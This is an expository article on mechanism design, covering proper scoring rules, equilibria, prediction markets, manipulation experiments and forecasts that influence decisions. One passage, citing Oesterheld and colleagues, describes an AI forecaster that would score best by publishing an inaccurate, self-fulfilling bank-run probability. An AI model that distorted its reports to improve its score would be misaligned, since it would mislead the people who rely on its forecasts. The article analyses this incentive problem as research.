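# Truthful equilibria in debates and prediction markets, and when honesty is the outcome to expect

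## What it means for truth-telling to be an equilibrium

In a truthful equilibrium, participants who are rewarded for making statements all make honest ones, and none of them could get a larger reward by changing only their own statement. The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs payment rules for people who know things the payer does not. Prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events, rely on this idea. So do proposals to have two AI models argue a question before a human judge, and schemes that reward reviewers or survey respondents for answers nobody can check.

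In all of these, someone has to make a decision, cannot establish the facts alone, and must pay others who can. A journal editor depends on referees, and a police officer who was not at the scene depends on witnesses. A "reporter" here is anyone who earns something by making a statement, such as a forecaster, trader, witness, debater or AI model. The payer sees what a reporter says but never what the reporter believes. A flat fee removes the motive to lie, but it also removes the motive to take trouble. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that forming an accurate belief takes effort, which a flat fee does not reward. The payment therefore has to depend on the report. The reporter will then look for the report that pays best, so the designer has to make the honest report pay best.

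### Paying for a forecast

The easiest case has one reporter and an event that the payer will eventually observe. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a payment, and the obvious formula rewards exaggeration. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a meteorologist who receives *p* if it rains and 1 − *p* if it does not, where *p* is the probability of rain in the forecast. If she believes that rain is 70% likely, an honest forecast earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns her 0.70. Under this rule, anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not maximizes their expected payment by claiming to be certain of it.

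A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest forecast has an expected score at least as high as any other forecast, whatever the forecaster believes. It is *strictly proper* if the honest forecast has a higher expected score than every other. Write S(*p*, *q*) for the expected score of someone who believes *q* and reports *p*. Propriety means S(*q*, *q*) ≥ S(*p*, *q*), and strict propriety means the two are equal only when *p* = *q*. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest, and John McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of the condition.

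The literature mostly uses two strictly proper rules. The Brier rule gives a penalty of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic rule gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. The meteorologist who believes 70% can expect the following rewards under each rule, with the Brier penalty written as a negative reward so that higher is better.

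| Report | Naive rule | Brier rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.58 | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Under the Brier rule, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term reflects the forecaster's uncertainty and doesn't depend on her report. The second is the square of her misstatement, so she minimizes the penalty by reporting *p* = *q*. Reporting 90% on a belief of 70% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected penalty, which is the gap in the table. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score changes with the report at the rate *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*. This rule penalizes false certainty much more heavily, with an infinite penalty for a forecaster who reports 100% and is wrong.

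Strictness matters because a rule that is merely proper can reward a lie as much as the truth. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the zero–one score as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. The score depends only on whether the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, so the meteorologist earns the same for 70% as for 90%. A flat fee is also proper in this weak sense, since she earns the same whether she reports her true belief or any other number.

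Strict propriety also leans on some assumptions about the forecaster and the event. She must care about average earnings and not about risk; a forecaster who dislikes risk can gain by shading her report towards 50%. She must be able to collect. Lehmann's example is a firm that asks an employee for the probability that it will go bankrupt next quarter: since a bankrupt firm pays nobody, the employee does best to answer zero. (The payer need not check every forecast, on the other hand. A fixed chance of checking scales every expected score alike and leaves the honest report on top.)

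The forecast must also not influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that do. It is partly motivated by AI forecasters, since the loss used to train large language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. In its example, a newspaper's AI model publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers react. The paper gives a formula for the reaction under which a published 10%, 60% or 90% comes out exactly right. Under the Brier rule, however, the best report is 100%. A run then has a probability of 94.6%, and the expected penalty is 0.054, against 0.09 for an accurate 90%. The forecaster scores better because reporting 100% makes the outcome more predictable, even though it overstates the probability of a run. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the highest-scoring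 forecast in such settings is almost never accurate, unless it claims that some outcome is impossible.

### Two reporters and one bridge

With a second reporter, one person's pay can depend on what the other does, so the question becomes one for game theory. Suppose the owner of a bridge cannot inspect it and hires two surveyors, Ada and Ben. Half of all such bridges have cracks. Each surveyor sees whether the bridge is cracked and reports "sound" or "cracked". The owner pays each surveyor 100 if the reports agree and nothing if they differ.

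A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others do. If Ben is honest, Ada's best response is to be honest too, which earns her 100 every time. Always saying "sound" would earn her 50 on average.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. Nash introduced the concept in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), and Holt and Roth give a test for it in *The Nash equilibrium* (2004): if all the players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. Ada and Ben pass this test when both are honest, but also when both always report the opposite of what they saw, or when both say "sound" without looking. The last case is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which the reports carry no information.

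A *dominant strategy* is a best response whatever the others do. If the owner were going to open up the bridge next month and pay 100 for each correct report, honesty would be dominant for Ada, and she could ignore Ben. A strictly proper scoring rule also makes honesty dominant for a lone forecaster.

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is the other's loss; a game with a fixed total to divide has the same incentives. Suppose the owner pays 100 in total, splitting it equally if the surveyors agree and otherwise giving it all to whichever of them persuades an engineer. The *value* of such a game is the amount a player can secure against any opponent, and by von Neumann's minmax theorem it is also the most that the opponent must concede. Here the value is 50, and each surveyor collects that amount whether both are honest or both lie. Both will be honest if the engineer sides with an honest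 surveyor over a lying one 80% of the time, and both will lie if the liar wins 60% of the time.

A *Stackelberg equilibrium* arises when one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. If Ada and Ben are again paid for agreeing, and Ada publishes her method in advance, Ben's best response is to copy her, so the outcome is whatever Ada prefers. A contractor who secretly paid her 10 for each report of "sound" could get both of them to report "sound".

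A *Bayesian equilibrium* extends Nash's idea to players who hold different private information. Each player's strategy is a rule for what to say given what she has seen, and it must maximise her expected pay given her beliefs about what the others have seen. In one example, Ada can inspect only the north end and Ben only the south, and a crack at one end makes a crack at the other 80% likely. If Ada finds a crack, reporting it earns her 80 on average and concealing it earns 20. If the likelihood were 40%, she would do better to conceal it, and honesty would not be an equilibrium.

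### Three claims about honesty

Someone who says that truth-telling is the default is making three claims, which people who write about these mechanisms often conflate. The first is that honesty is an equilibrium. The second is that no dishonest equilibrium exists, or at least that none gives players as high a payoff. The third is that real people or learning algorithms reach the honest equilibrium when they play.

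Theorems about honesty usually show that it is an equilibrium, which is the easiest property to obtain. The reason is the revelation principle, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets out in *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), its background paper for that year's economics prize. Given any equilibrium of any game, a designer can build a mechanism that asks each player for their private information and then makes the move for them that they would have made in that equilibrium. Nobody can gain by lying to this mechanism, because a profitable lie would have been a profitable move in the original game. So every equilibrium outcome of every mechanism can also be reached by an equilibrium in which everyone reports honestly. Knowing that a mechanism has a truthful equilibrium therefore tells us rather little, since one is nearly always available.

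The same construction does not show what other equilibria the machine has. The Academy's paper warns that participants may end up in a worse one, and credits Eric Maskin with the first general treatment of the problem, in 1977. Economists now speak of *partial implementation* when the outcome they want is an equilibrium and of *full implementation* when every equilibrium produces it. *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (2024) treats it as well known that mechanisms which simply ask for private information generally have unwanted equilibria. *Market tallies* (2026), on the design of efficient trade, proves that truthful reporting is an equilibrium but states that it does not prove it is the only one. It then describes an equilibrium with false reports in which nobody trades.

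Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an exact condition for ignoring this gap. For the designer to lose nothing in every environment by considering only truthful mechanisms, she must judge each mechanism by its best equilibrium and assume that the players will choose it. Whitmeyer calls this a principle of optimism. The proof sketch uses two players who each receive 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Honesty by both and lying by both are strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse, and the payoffs do not favour the honest one.

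Whitmeyer also proposes a remedy, in which the designer adds side payments that average zero as long as the others report honestly. When the frequencies of the players' reports drift from the honest ones, the payments give the players reason to keep changing their reports in response to one another. If the payments are large enough, truth becomes the only equilibrium. But the result requires that the players' private information be statistically independent and that each player care only about their own information. Ada and Ben are looking at the same bridge, so what one has seen is strong evidence of what the other has seen. The theorem therefore does not cover them, or most other reporters whom anyone would want to compare.

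Nash observed that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. To show that no dishonest equilibrium gives the players payoffs as high as the honest one, the designer of such a game therefore has to show that no dishonest equilibrium exists.

In other cases, the dishonest equilibrium can pay more than the honest one. Suppose inspecting the bridge costs each surveyor 10. Each earns 90 after that cost if both inspect and report honestly, but 100 if both stay at home and write "sound". Ada's expected payoff is higher from inspecting only if she is more than 60% confident that Ben will inspect too. Honesty is still a strict equilibrium, but it pays less than the alternative and requires each surveyor to be more confident that the other will do the same.

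Even when honesty is an equilibrium, people may not play it. Holt and Roth distinguish equilibrium as advice from equilibrium as prediction. Good advice to all the players has to be an equilibrium, because otherwise at least one of them would do better by ignoring it when everyone else followed it. As for prediction, players reach equilibrium quickly in some laboratory games and persistently fail to in others. The Prisoner's Dilemma began in January 1950 as a RAND Corporation experiment meant to show that Nash's new equilibrium concept might predict behaviour badly, and players have cooperated in it at least part of the time ever since. People must also understand how their pay depends on what they report. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for eliciting reports that can't be checked and judged the evidence for them sparse and weak, largely because participants cannot understand the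 rules.

No known learning process is both feasible to compute at each step and sure to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, despite more than seventy years of attempts (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*). This weakens the common reply that players who begin badly will learn. A process that moves straight towards a chosen equilibrium would reach it, but computing the first step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no feasible process exists unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. Their conjecture is about processes that work in all games, and a particular mechanism may well be one of the easy ones. Even then, the process may converge on "sound, sound".

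Two-player zero-sum games are among the easier cases for learning to reach equilibrium. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) describes how, when both players use standard learning methods, the average of their play over time approaches equilibrium, while their day-to-day play tends to cycle. If the payoffs vary periodically, even the average can fail to approach equilibrium, although the equilibrium stays the same. An owner who buys one report on one bridge gets a single day's play, which may be far from equilibrium even when the average is close.

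Strict dominance removes most of these problems. If honesty is every reporter's best strategy whatever the others do, there is no dishonest equilibrium, and a reporter need not guess how others will behave. Designers have come close to this outside the laboratory. Holt and Roth report that the clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals uses a procedure under which applicants can safely be told to list their true preferences, however other applicants rank the same jobs.

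### What settles the payment

How close a mechanism can come to making truth-telling a dominant strategy depends heavily on whether an observed event, a judge's verdict, or other people's reports determine the payment.

A truthful equilibrium has the strongest basis when reports can be scored against an event. Scoring rules work this way, as do two mechanisms derived from them: market scoring rules, which pay each trader for improving on the previous forecast, and joint scoring rules, which make one forecaster's pay depend on another's forecast. However, the event has to become observable. Someone who asks advisers about two policies and adopts one will never observe what the other would have done.

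A judge can settle questions that no event will settle in time. In a debate, two reporters argue and the judge's verdict determines how they split the reward. A market can also pay traders for predicting the judge's final opinion. In both cases the reward depends on what the judge comes to believe, so honesty pays to the extent that the truth is more persuasive. Ada and Ben's engineer was a judge of this kind, and whether honesty paid depended on whether the engineer sided with liars 20% of the time or 60%.

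When there is neither an event nor a judge to check reports against, the payer can still compare reports with one another, a method called *peer prediction*. Lehmann's examples include side effects that only the patient feels and forecasts of outcomes the payer may not live to see. He advises keeping such methods for questions like these and using the facts whenever they are available, because a reporter whose pay depends on other reporters has to think about what they will say. Some mechanisms that appear to pay based on events actually pay based on reports. For example, if holders of a digital token vote on what the result of an election was, the money traders make in a prediction market on that election depends on other people's reports.

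## Prediction markets settled by an event

A sponsor who wants to know what many people think about one event could pay each of them by a proper scoring rule. Her bill would then grow with the number of forecasters, and she would still have to combine their different answers into one, which is hard. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, cites a result about three conditions that seem reasonable for a method of combining forecasts. It shows that a method meeting any two of them must copy one person's forecast and ignore everyone else's.

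An ordinary betting market produces a single number, the price of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. But every bet needs someone on the other side. If one person knows something about a question and the others know that they don't, the others should stay out, and the price never reflects what that person knows. Experts have a similar reason to hold back, because an offer to bet suggests that whoever makes it has good information. The no-trade theorem in economics describes the extreme case, in which rational traders who start from the same beliefs and care only about their winnings never bet against each other.

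Hanson's answer is the market scoring rule, in which the traders take turns using a single scoring rule and the sponsor provides the money.

### Replacing the last forecast

The sponsor opens the market by posting a forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast with their own at any time. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives the score of the forecast they posted minus the score of the forecast they replaced. The difference can be negative, so traders deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss. The table shows a market that opens at 50% and uses the logarithmic rule with base 2, so payments are measured in bits.

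| Trade | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First trader moves 50% to 70% | +0.49 | −0.74 |
| Second trader moves 70% to 60% | −0.22 | +0.42 |
| Third trader moves 60% to 90% | +0.58 | −2.00 |
| Sponsor pays in total | 0.85 | −2.32 |

The score of the 70% forecast enters this account twice, once as a payment to the first trader and once as a charge to the second. The two entries cancel, and so do those for the 60% forecast. Writing *s* for the score and *p*₀ to *p*₃ for the successive forecasts, the sum is

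[*s*(*p*₁) − *s*(*p*₀)] + [*s*(*p*₂) − *s*(*p*₁)] + [*s*(*p*₃) − *s*(*p*₂)] = *s*(*p*₃) − *s*(*p*₀).

A thousand trades therefore cost the sponsor no more than a single trade that ends at the same forecast. She loses the most, one bit in this market, when the final forecast is 100% and comes true. If *n* outcomes start out equally likely, she can lose at most *b* log *n*, where *b* is the amount she pays per unit of score. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that a sponsor who opens the market at her own belief can expect to pay at most the entropy of that belief, a measure of its uncertainty. For an event she thinks 25% likely, the entropy is 0.81 bits.

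Traders can ignore scores, because the rule is equivalent to a machine that buys and sells contracts and raises its price a little with each one it sells. If the sponsor pays $100 per bit, moving the forecast from 50% to 70% is the same as buying 122.2 contracts for a total of $73.70. Each contract is worth $1 if the event happens, so the buyer makes $48.50 if it happens and loses $73.70 if it does not. These are the figures in the table's first row multiplied by 100.

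A trader who expects to trade only once is in the lone forecaster's position and should be honest, because she can't change the score of the forecast she replaces, only the score of her own. If she believes *q* and finds the market at *p*, the logarithmic rule gives her an expected profit of

*q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

which is positive whenever *q* and *p* differ. Someone who believes 70% and finds the market at 50% can expect to make 0.12 bits. She needs nobody to bet against, and one informed person is enough to move the price.

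The caveats about risk and ability to pay that apply to a lone forecaster also apply in a prediction market. Influence over the event may matter less, since Oesterheld and colleagues find that the market price ends up at or near a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it.

Designers usually choose the logarithmic version, partly because it works well for related questions. Suppose a market covers rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and a trader bets that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday. Under the logarithmic rule, her bet does not change the forecast for Monday. Hanson proves that no other rule has this property when there are three or more outcomes. Forecasting all the combinations also costs the sponsor no more than forecasting the individual days, although computing the prices can become very hard.

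### Two coins

The argument for honesty no longer holds when a trader can trade more than once, because her first trade affects how others trade and therefore what she earns on her second. Suppose an event happens only if two independent fair coins both land heads. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. Alice may trade first and third, Bob trades second, and the market opens at the correct starting probability of 25%.

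Suppose Alice trades honestly at once. If her coin shows heads, she moves the forecast to 50%, which earns her 1 bit if Bob's coin is also heads and loses her 0.58 bits if it is not. If her coin shows tails, she moves the forecast to zero and earns 0.42 bits. Her average is 0.31 bits. Bob then trades knowing both coins. If Alice's coin was heads, he moves the forecast from 50% to either 100% or zero, depending on his own coin, and earns 1 bit. If hers was tails, the forecast is already zero and he earns nothing. His average is 0.5 bits.

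If Alice waits until Bob has traded, he makes 0.31 bits and she makes 0.5, the reverse of what they make when she trades first. Whoever trades second gets the larger share of a total that is 0.81 bits either way. That total is the entropy of a 25% forecast, and it is fixed because the forecast reflects both coins by the end of the third round.

Alice can also bluff. Suppose Bob expects her to be honest, and her coin shows tails. She moves the forecast to 50% as though she had seen heads, which loses her 0.58 bits. If Bob has heads, he believes the event is certain and moves the forecast to 100%. Alice then moves it to zero and gains the infinite amount that Bob loses for being certain and wrong. (In practice Bob couldn't put down the deposit that a forecast of 100% requires.) Immediate honesty is therefore not an equilibrium of this game.

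A sensible Bob would not trust Alice completely. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) solves a version in which her first trade must either be honest or imitate heads. For fair coins, its formula has her play honestly two thirds of the time and claim heads the rest of the time, whatever she saw. If Bob has heads and sees her move to 50%, he then moves only to 75%. As a result, when Alice has tails, she earns 0.42 bits whether she bluffs or trades honestly, so she has no reason to prefer either. Her average over heads and tails is also 0.42 bits, more than honesty would have earned her and less than silence.

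If the rules also let her stay silent, silence is an equilibrium, because Bob could respond to any other first move by forming a belief about her coin that leaves her no better off than waiting. In this equilibrium, Bob learns nothing from her until he has already traded.

Now suppose Alice and Bob have the same information, because there is only one coin and both have seen it. The market on heads opens at 50%. Whoever trades first moves the forecast to 0% or 100% and earns a full bit, and the other earns nothing. Delaying would be a mistake for Alice, and so would bluffing, since Bob has seen the coin and can't be fooled.

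### Who hurries and who waits

Most real markets fall somewhere between these two cases. Chen and colleagues prove results for two broad kinds of information. In their first example, traders bet on whether a manufacturer used good or bad materials. Each trader owns one of the products, which has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials were good and a 10% chance if they were bad. Once you know which materials were used, learning one owner's experience doesn't help you predict another's. Statisticians call such evidence *conditionally independent*. If the evidence is conditionally independent and every observation carries some distinct information, immediate honesty is the only equilibrium, however many rounds there are.

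Their other kind of evidence consists of pieces that are independent to begin with and together determine the outcome, as votes determine an election result. If each trader's evidence always matters, whatever the others have seen, then immediate honesty is not an equilibrium. The coin example doesn't meet this condition, because Bob's coin is irrelevant once Alice has tails, but the infinite bluff shows that immediate honesty is not an equilibrium there either.

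The proof for three rounds uses the fact that Alice and Bob together earn the same total whatever she does first, so she should do whatever leaves Bob the least. One product owner's breakage is evidence that the next owner has had one too. Her report therefore makes his less informative, and publishing it early reduces what he can earn. Alice's coin, by contrast, doesn't help anyone guess Bob's. Revealing it only makes his coin more decisive on average, which raises what he can earn from it. *The Structure of Signals*, a 2012 work on games with private information, explains bluffing in much the same way. It argues that when signals are independent draws given the outcome, getting the benefit of the first signal matters more than holding out for the combination.

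The two kinds of evidence don't cover every case. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) covers the rest with a distinction borrowed from the economics of goods. Two pieces of information are *substitutes* if each adds less to the expected score once the other is known, and *complements* if each adds more. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes. Temperature and dew point are more like complements, because neither is much help in predicting rain by itself, but knowing that they are close together helps a lot.

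If the traders' information is made up of substitutes in a strong sense, which also covers partial and garbled versions of each signal, then in every equilibrium traders reveal what they know as early as they can. If it is made up of complements in the same sense, they hold back for as long as they can. Both results assume that others can infer a trader's information from her honest forecast. Converses also hold. If the information does not meet the strong definition of substitutes, then for some order of trading, no equilibrium of the standard kind has every trader reporting immediately.

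Whether traders' pieces of information are substitutes depends on the scoring rule. Chen and Waggoner looked for a general way for a sponsor to choose a rule that makes them substitutes, but mostly found impossibility results. A sponsor also usually won't know how her traders' information is related, so she can't tell in advance whether they will reveal it right away or hold it back.

The market's operator can pay less for late trades. Chen and colleagues analyse a market that shrinks the payment by a fixed factor each round, and prove that the price then approaches the fully informed forecast at an exponential rate in every equilibrium. For Alice and her coin, a discount of a little over a fifth per round would cancel the average gain from waiting. It would not make her honest, because she can gain an unlimited amount by fooling a trusting Bob, and no discount of this kind offsets that.

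### What the closing price contains

Delay matters less to a sponsor who needs the forecast only when the market closes. In every equilibrium, traders are honest at their last opportunity to trade, because they have no later profit to protect. The sponsor still needs to know whether these last trades together produce the forecast that the traders would make if they pooled their information.

Traders sometimes fail to combine what they know, even when everyone is honest throughout. If the event instead happens when the two coins match, Alice believes it has a 50% chance whether she sees heads or tails, and the same goes for Bob. Between them they know the answer for certain, but neither has a reason to move the market from its opening forecast of 50%. A forecast summarizes what a trader knows, and here it leaves out how the trader's coin landed, which the other trader needs to know.

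Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, uses an example of this form to distinguish contracts on which traders can get stuck in this way from those on which they can't. He calls the second kind *separable*. Whatever the starting beliefs, if a separable contract's value is still in doubt, at least one trader might hold information that would change the forecast. In every equilibrium, the price of a separable contract converges to the value implied by the traders' pooled information as the close approaches. For any other contract, there are starting beliefs under which the price fails to converge to that value in at least one equilibrium. A contract that pays out in exactly one combination of circumstances is always separable, so a market on "both heads" reaches the right answer by the close, however much Alice delays or bluffs.

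In his proof, Ostrovsky imagines an outsider who watches the trades and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the value was still in doubt, some trader could repeatedly profit by moving the price, so she would not be playing her best response. The argument requires unlimited rounds of trading before the market closes. It also shows what happens in an equilibrium but not that one exists, and Ostrovsky left existence open for the undiscounted market scoring rule. He names Ford, Best Buy and General Electric among the companies then running internal markets on this design.

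This is a strong result, since it rules out bad equilibria as well as supplying a good one, but later work has found it fragile. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, show that a small change in what traders privately know can stop a contract from being separable. They also show that if traders can buy further information, nearly all contracts aggregate information as the cost of buying it falls. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, show that when traders dislike bets with uncertain odds, even separable contracts can fail to aggregate information, and the sponsor's choice of opening price can affect how much information the market gathers. Results from their laboratory markets supported this.

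### The price of a small lie

The Brier rule penalizes small lies lightly because the expected penalty grows with the square of the misstatement. Shading a report by 10 percentage points incurs a quarter of the penalty for shading it by 20.

People do misreport under strictly proper rules. Hanson mentioned that a standard remedy for forecasters' dislike of risk is to pay them in lottery tickets, so that a better score gives them a better chance of a fixed prize. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested a rule of this type in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). Participants who received more information about the payments misreported more, mostly by moving their answers towards the middle. When the experimenters presented the same payments as a plain choice between lotteries, most participants did not pick the one that is best in theory. In a Brier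 version of the lottery, someone who believes 70% wins with probability 79% if she reports 70% and 75% if she reports 50%, and this four-point difference may be too small to make people work out which report is best.

An experimenter can respond by telling participants less about the formula, but traders in a market need the formula to know what they are paying. A market also doesn't depend on every trader getting the forecast right, because when one leaves it in the wrong place, others can profit by moving it back.

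The low cost of small lies also matters when a trader has a stake in the price itself. Politicians have bet on themselves to look more likely to win, and in 2003 the American government cancelled a planned market on geopolitical events amid worries that terrorists would trade in it to mislead onlookers. Suppose a Brier market pays $100 per unit of score, and a trader who believes 40% also gains 20 cents for every percentage point on the final price. Posting 50% costs her $1 in expected score and brings her $2 from outside, and no other forecast does better. In general she adds *k*/2*b* to her honest forecast, where *k* is the outside gain from moving the price all the way from 0 to 100% and *b* is what the market pays per unit of score. However small her stake, she misreports a little. A sponsor who doubles *b* halves the distortion, at the price of doubling her own possible loss. (When a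 price decides which policy goes ahead, everyone whom the policy affects has a stake of this kind.)

That calculation assumes she trades last. A later trader who believes the probability is 40% can expect to earn $1 by undoing her trade, so in effect a manipulator subsidizes honest traders. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models this idea. The other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants, but they allow for the average of the prices she might want, so that average has no effect. The more uncertain they are about her aim, the more an informed trader can earn, so more of them choose to become informed, and the price can be more accurate on average than it would have been without her.

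### Attempts at manipulation

Laboratory results partly support this. In an experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, published in 2006, some traders earned a bonus that depended on the market price. They bid higher, but the other traders changed the prices at which they would accept a trade, and the manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, the bonus depended instead on what uninformed observers forecast from the prices. Traders again tried to push the price, and the experimenters found no evidence that this made the observers' forecasts worse. In other laboratory markets, manipulators who had plenty of money and whose only aim was to manipulate could stop prices from carrying information, although the bids and offers that nobody had yet accepted remained informative. Observers who saw only a summary of prices in such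 markets did no better than a coin toss.

A laboratory can run only a few markets, usually with students betting on abstract quantities such as the number of balls in an urn. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 live markets on Manifold, a platform where users trade in its own currency on topics from elections to AI progress. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three treatments: a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5, or no bet. They then tracked the 10-point gap between the markets they had pushed up and those they had pushed down.

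The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. It would have closed quickly if other traders simply corrected mistakes. In an earlier racetrack experiment, the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on horses and cancelled them some minutes later, and their effect on the odds was gone within about 20 minutes. But races end quickly, and regular bettors may largely agree on what a horse's odds should be.

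The effect of the random bets could have persisted even if Manifold's traders were careful. In an honest equilibrium, a price change is evidence that someone has learned something, so a trader who sees one should move her own belief part of the way toward the new price. She can't tell an experimenter's random bet from an informed one. Rasooly and Rozzi's model of trading includes this kind of learning, and it predicts the partial, slowing correction they observed. Traders' trust in price changes lets the price gather information, but it also makes bluffing worthwhile, as Bob found.

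It is unclear how far the result extends to bigger markets. The experimenters excluded any market where moving the price 5 points would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, about $2 at the time, so the sample leans towards markets that were cheap to move. An average of 27 people had traded in each one. The price changes were also small enough to look plausible, and traders might have resisted a 40-point jump more strongly. The use of play money seems a less serious problem. Users could turn their winnings into charitable donations, Manifold's prices were well calibrated (events priced near 40% happened about 40% of the time), and a follow-up on markets whose currency traders could redeem for dollars gave broadly similar results.

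In the sample, markets recovered further when they had more traders, more activity, or a duplicate on Metaculus, a forecasting site where traders could look up another estimate. This suggests that it should be harder to distort prices for long on a market like Polymarket, which handled about $7 billion of trades in 2024, than on a question with 27 traders and no other published forecast. But sponsors often most want a market on questions that have no other forecast.

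## Two forecasters advising on a decision

People often ask for a forecast to help them make a decision, and acting on the forecast can change the event it describes. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for them can be accurate, because any figure up to 70% leaves their risk at 90% and any higher figure lowers it to 20%. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%. Under the Brier rule, its expected penalty is 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any higher figure. A forecaster who wants a good score will therefore report 70%, so these patients won't get the extra care and their risk of death will be 90% instead of 20%.

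When a forecast has less influence on the event, the distortion is smaller. Suppose that raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the probability of the event by *k* points, where *k* is less than a half. The forecast *p* that minimizes the expected Brier penalty differs from the true probability by *k*(*p* − ½), so it errs towards certainty. For example, if the probability is 58% plus a fifth of the forecast, a forecast of 72.5% would be accurate, but the best-scoring forecast is 80%, and publishing it makes the true probability 74%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove limits on the error for scoring rules in general, and errors above 5 to 10% were common in their simulations. For an event with two outcomes, a sponsor who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can design a rule that makes the error as small as she likes, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible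 for three or more outcomes.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one of the risk with extra care and one of the risk without it. Each describes what happens after a particular choice, so neither can change the event it is about. But together they determine the choice, and the hospital can score only the forecast for the option it took. A death rate of 90% is easier to predict than one of 20%, so the forecaster does best to report a 90% risk without the care and an even higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care and never finds out that the forecast for extra care was false.

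### A lie that nobody can check

Othman and Sandholm (2010) analysed this problem with an example, adapted here to a bridge. The owner can brace the bridge, which gives it a 50% chance of lasting ten years, or patch it, which gives it a 25% chance. Ada knows both figures. The owner asks her for them, chooses the repair she rates higher, and pays her ten years later by the logarithmic rule.

If Ada is honest, the owner braces the bridge, and Ada's expected score is

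0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69.

If she reports 20% for bracing and 25% for patching, the owner patches the bridge, and her expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

Ada gains by making the better repair sound worse than it is. She doesn't otherwise care which repair the owner makes, but a bridge that will probably fail is easier to forecast than one that is about as likely to stand as to fail.

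Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule prevents this if there is one forecaster and the owner always takes the option that looks best. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes leaves the payments unchanged, so the forecaster earns nothing extra for a good outcome. Such rules fail a fairly modest condition called *quasi-strict propriety*, which requires that the owner end up with the best option and an honest forecast for it, and that nobody gain by lying about the other options.

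Markets have a similar weakness. In 1999 Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which a sponsor runs one market for each option and cancels the trades on every option she does not take. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* how the last trader could exploit this. Suppose a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The forecasts are 67% for solar and 40% for wind, but the trader believes solar's chance is 33%. If she reports this, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she has not corrected the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and pays her for correcting the solar forecast. A trader in such a market therefore gains by steering the decision towards the option that the previous trader got most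 wrong, whether or not it is the most predictable.

### Drawing lots and sharing profits

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by having the decision maker draw lots. She gives every option some chance, takes the one that comes up, and divides the forecaster's score by the chance that option had. Suppose the bridge owner makes the better-looking repair 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Ada's expected payment is

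0.9 × (score for one repair ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for the other ÷ 0.1),

which is just the sum of the two scores. It makes no difference to her which repair the owner favours. Honesty earns her −1.26 and her old lie −1.48. Chen and colleagues compare the owner to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives extra weight to those she seldom marks.

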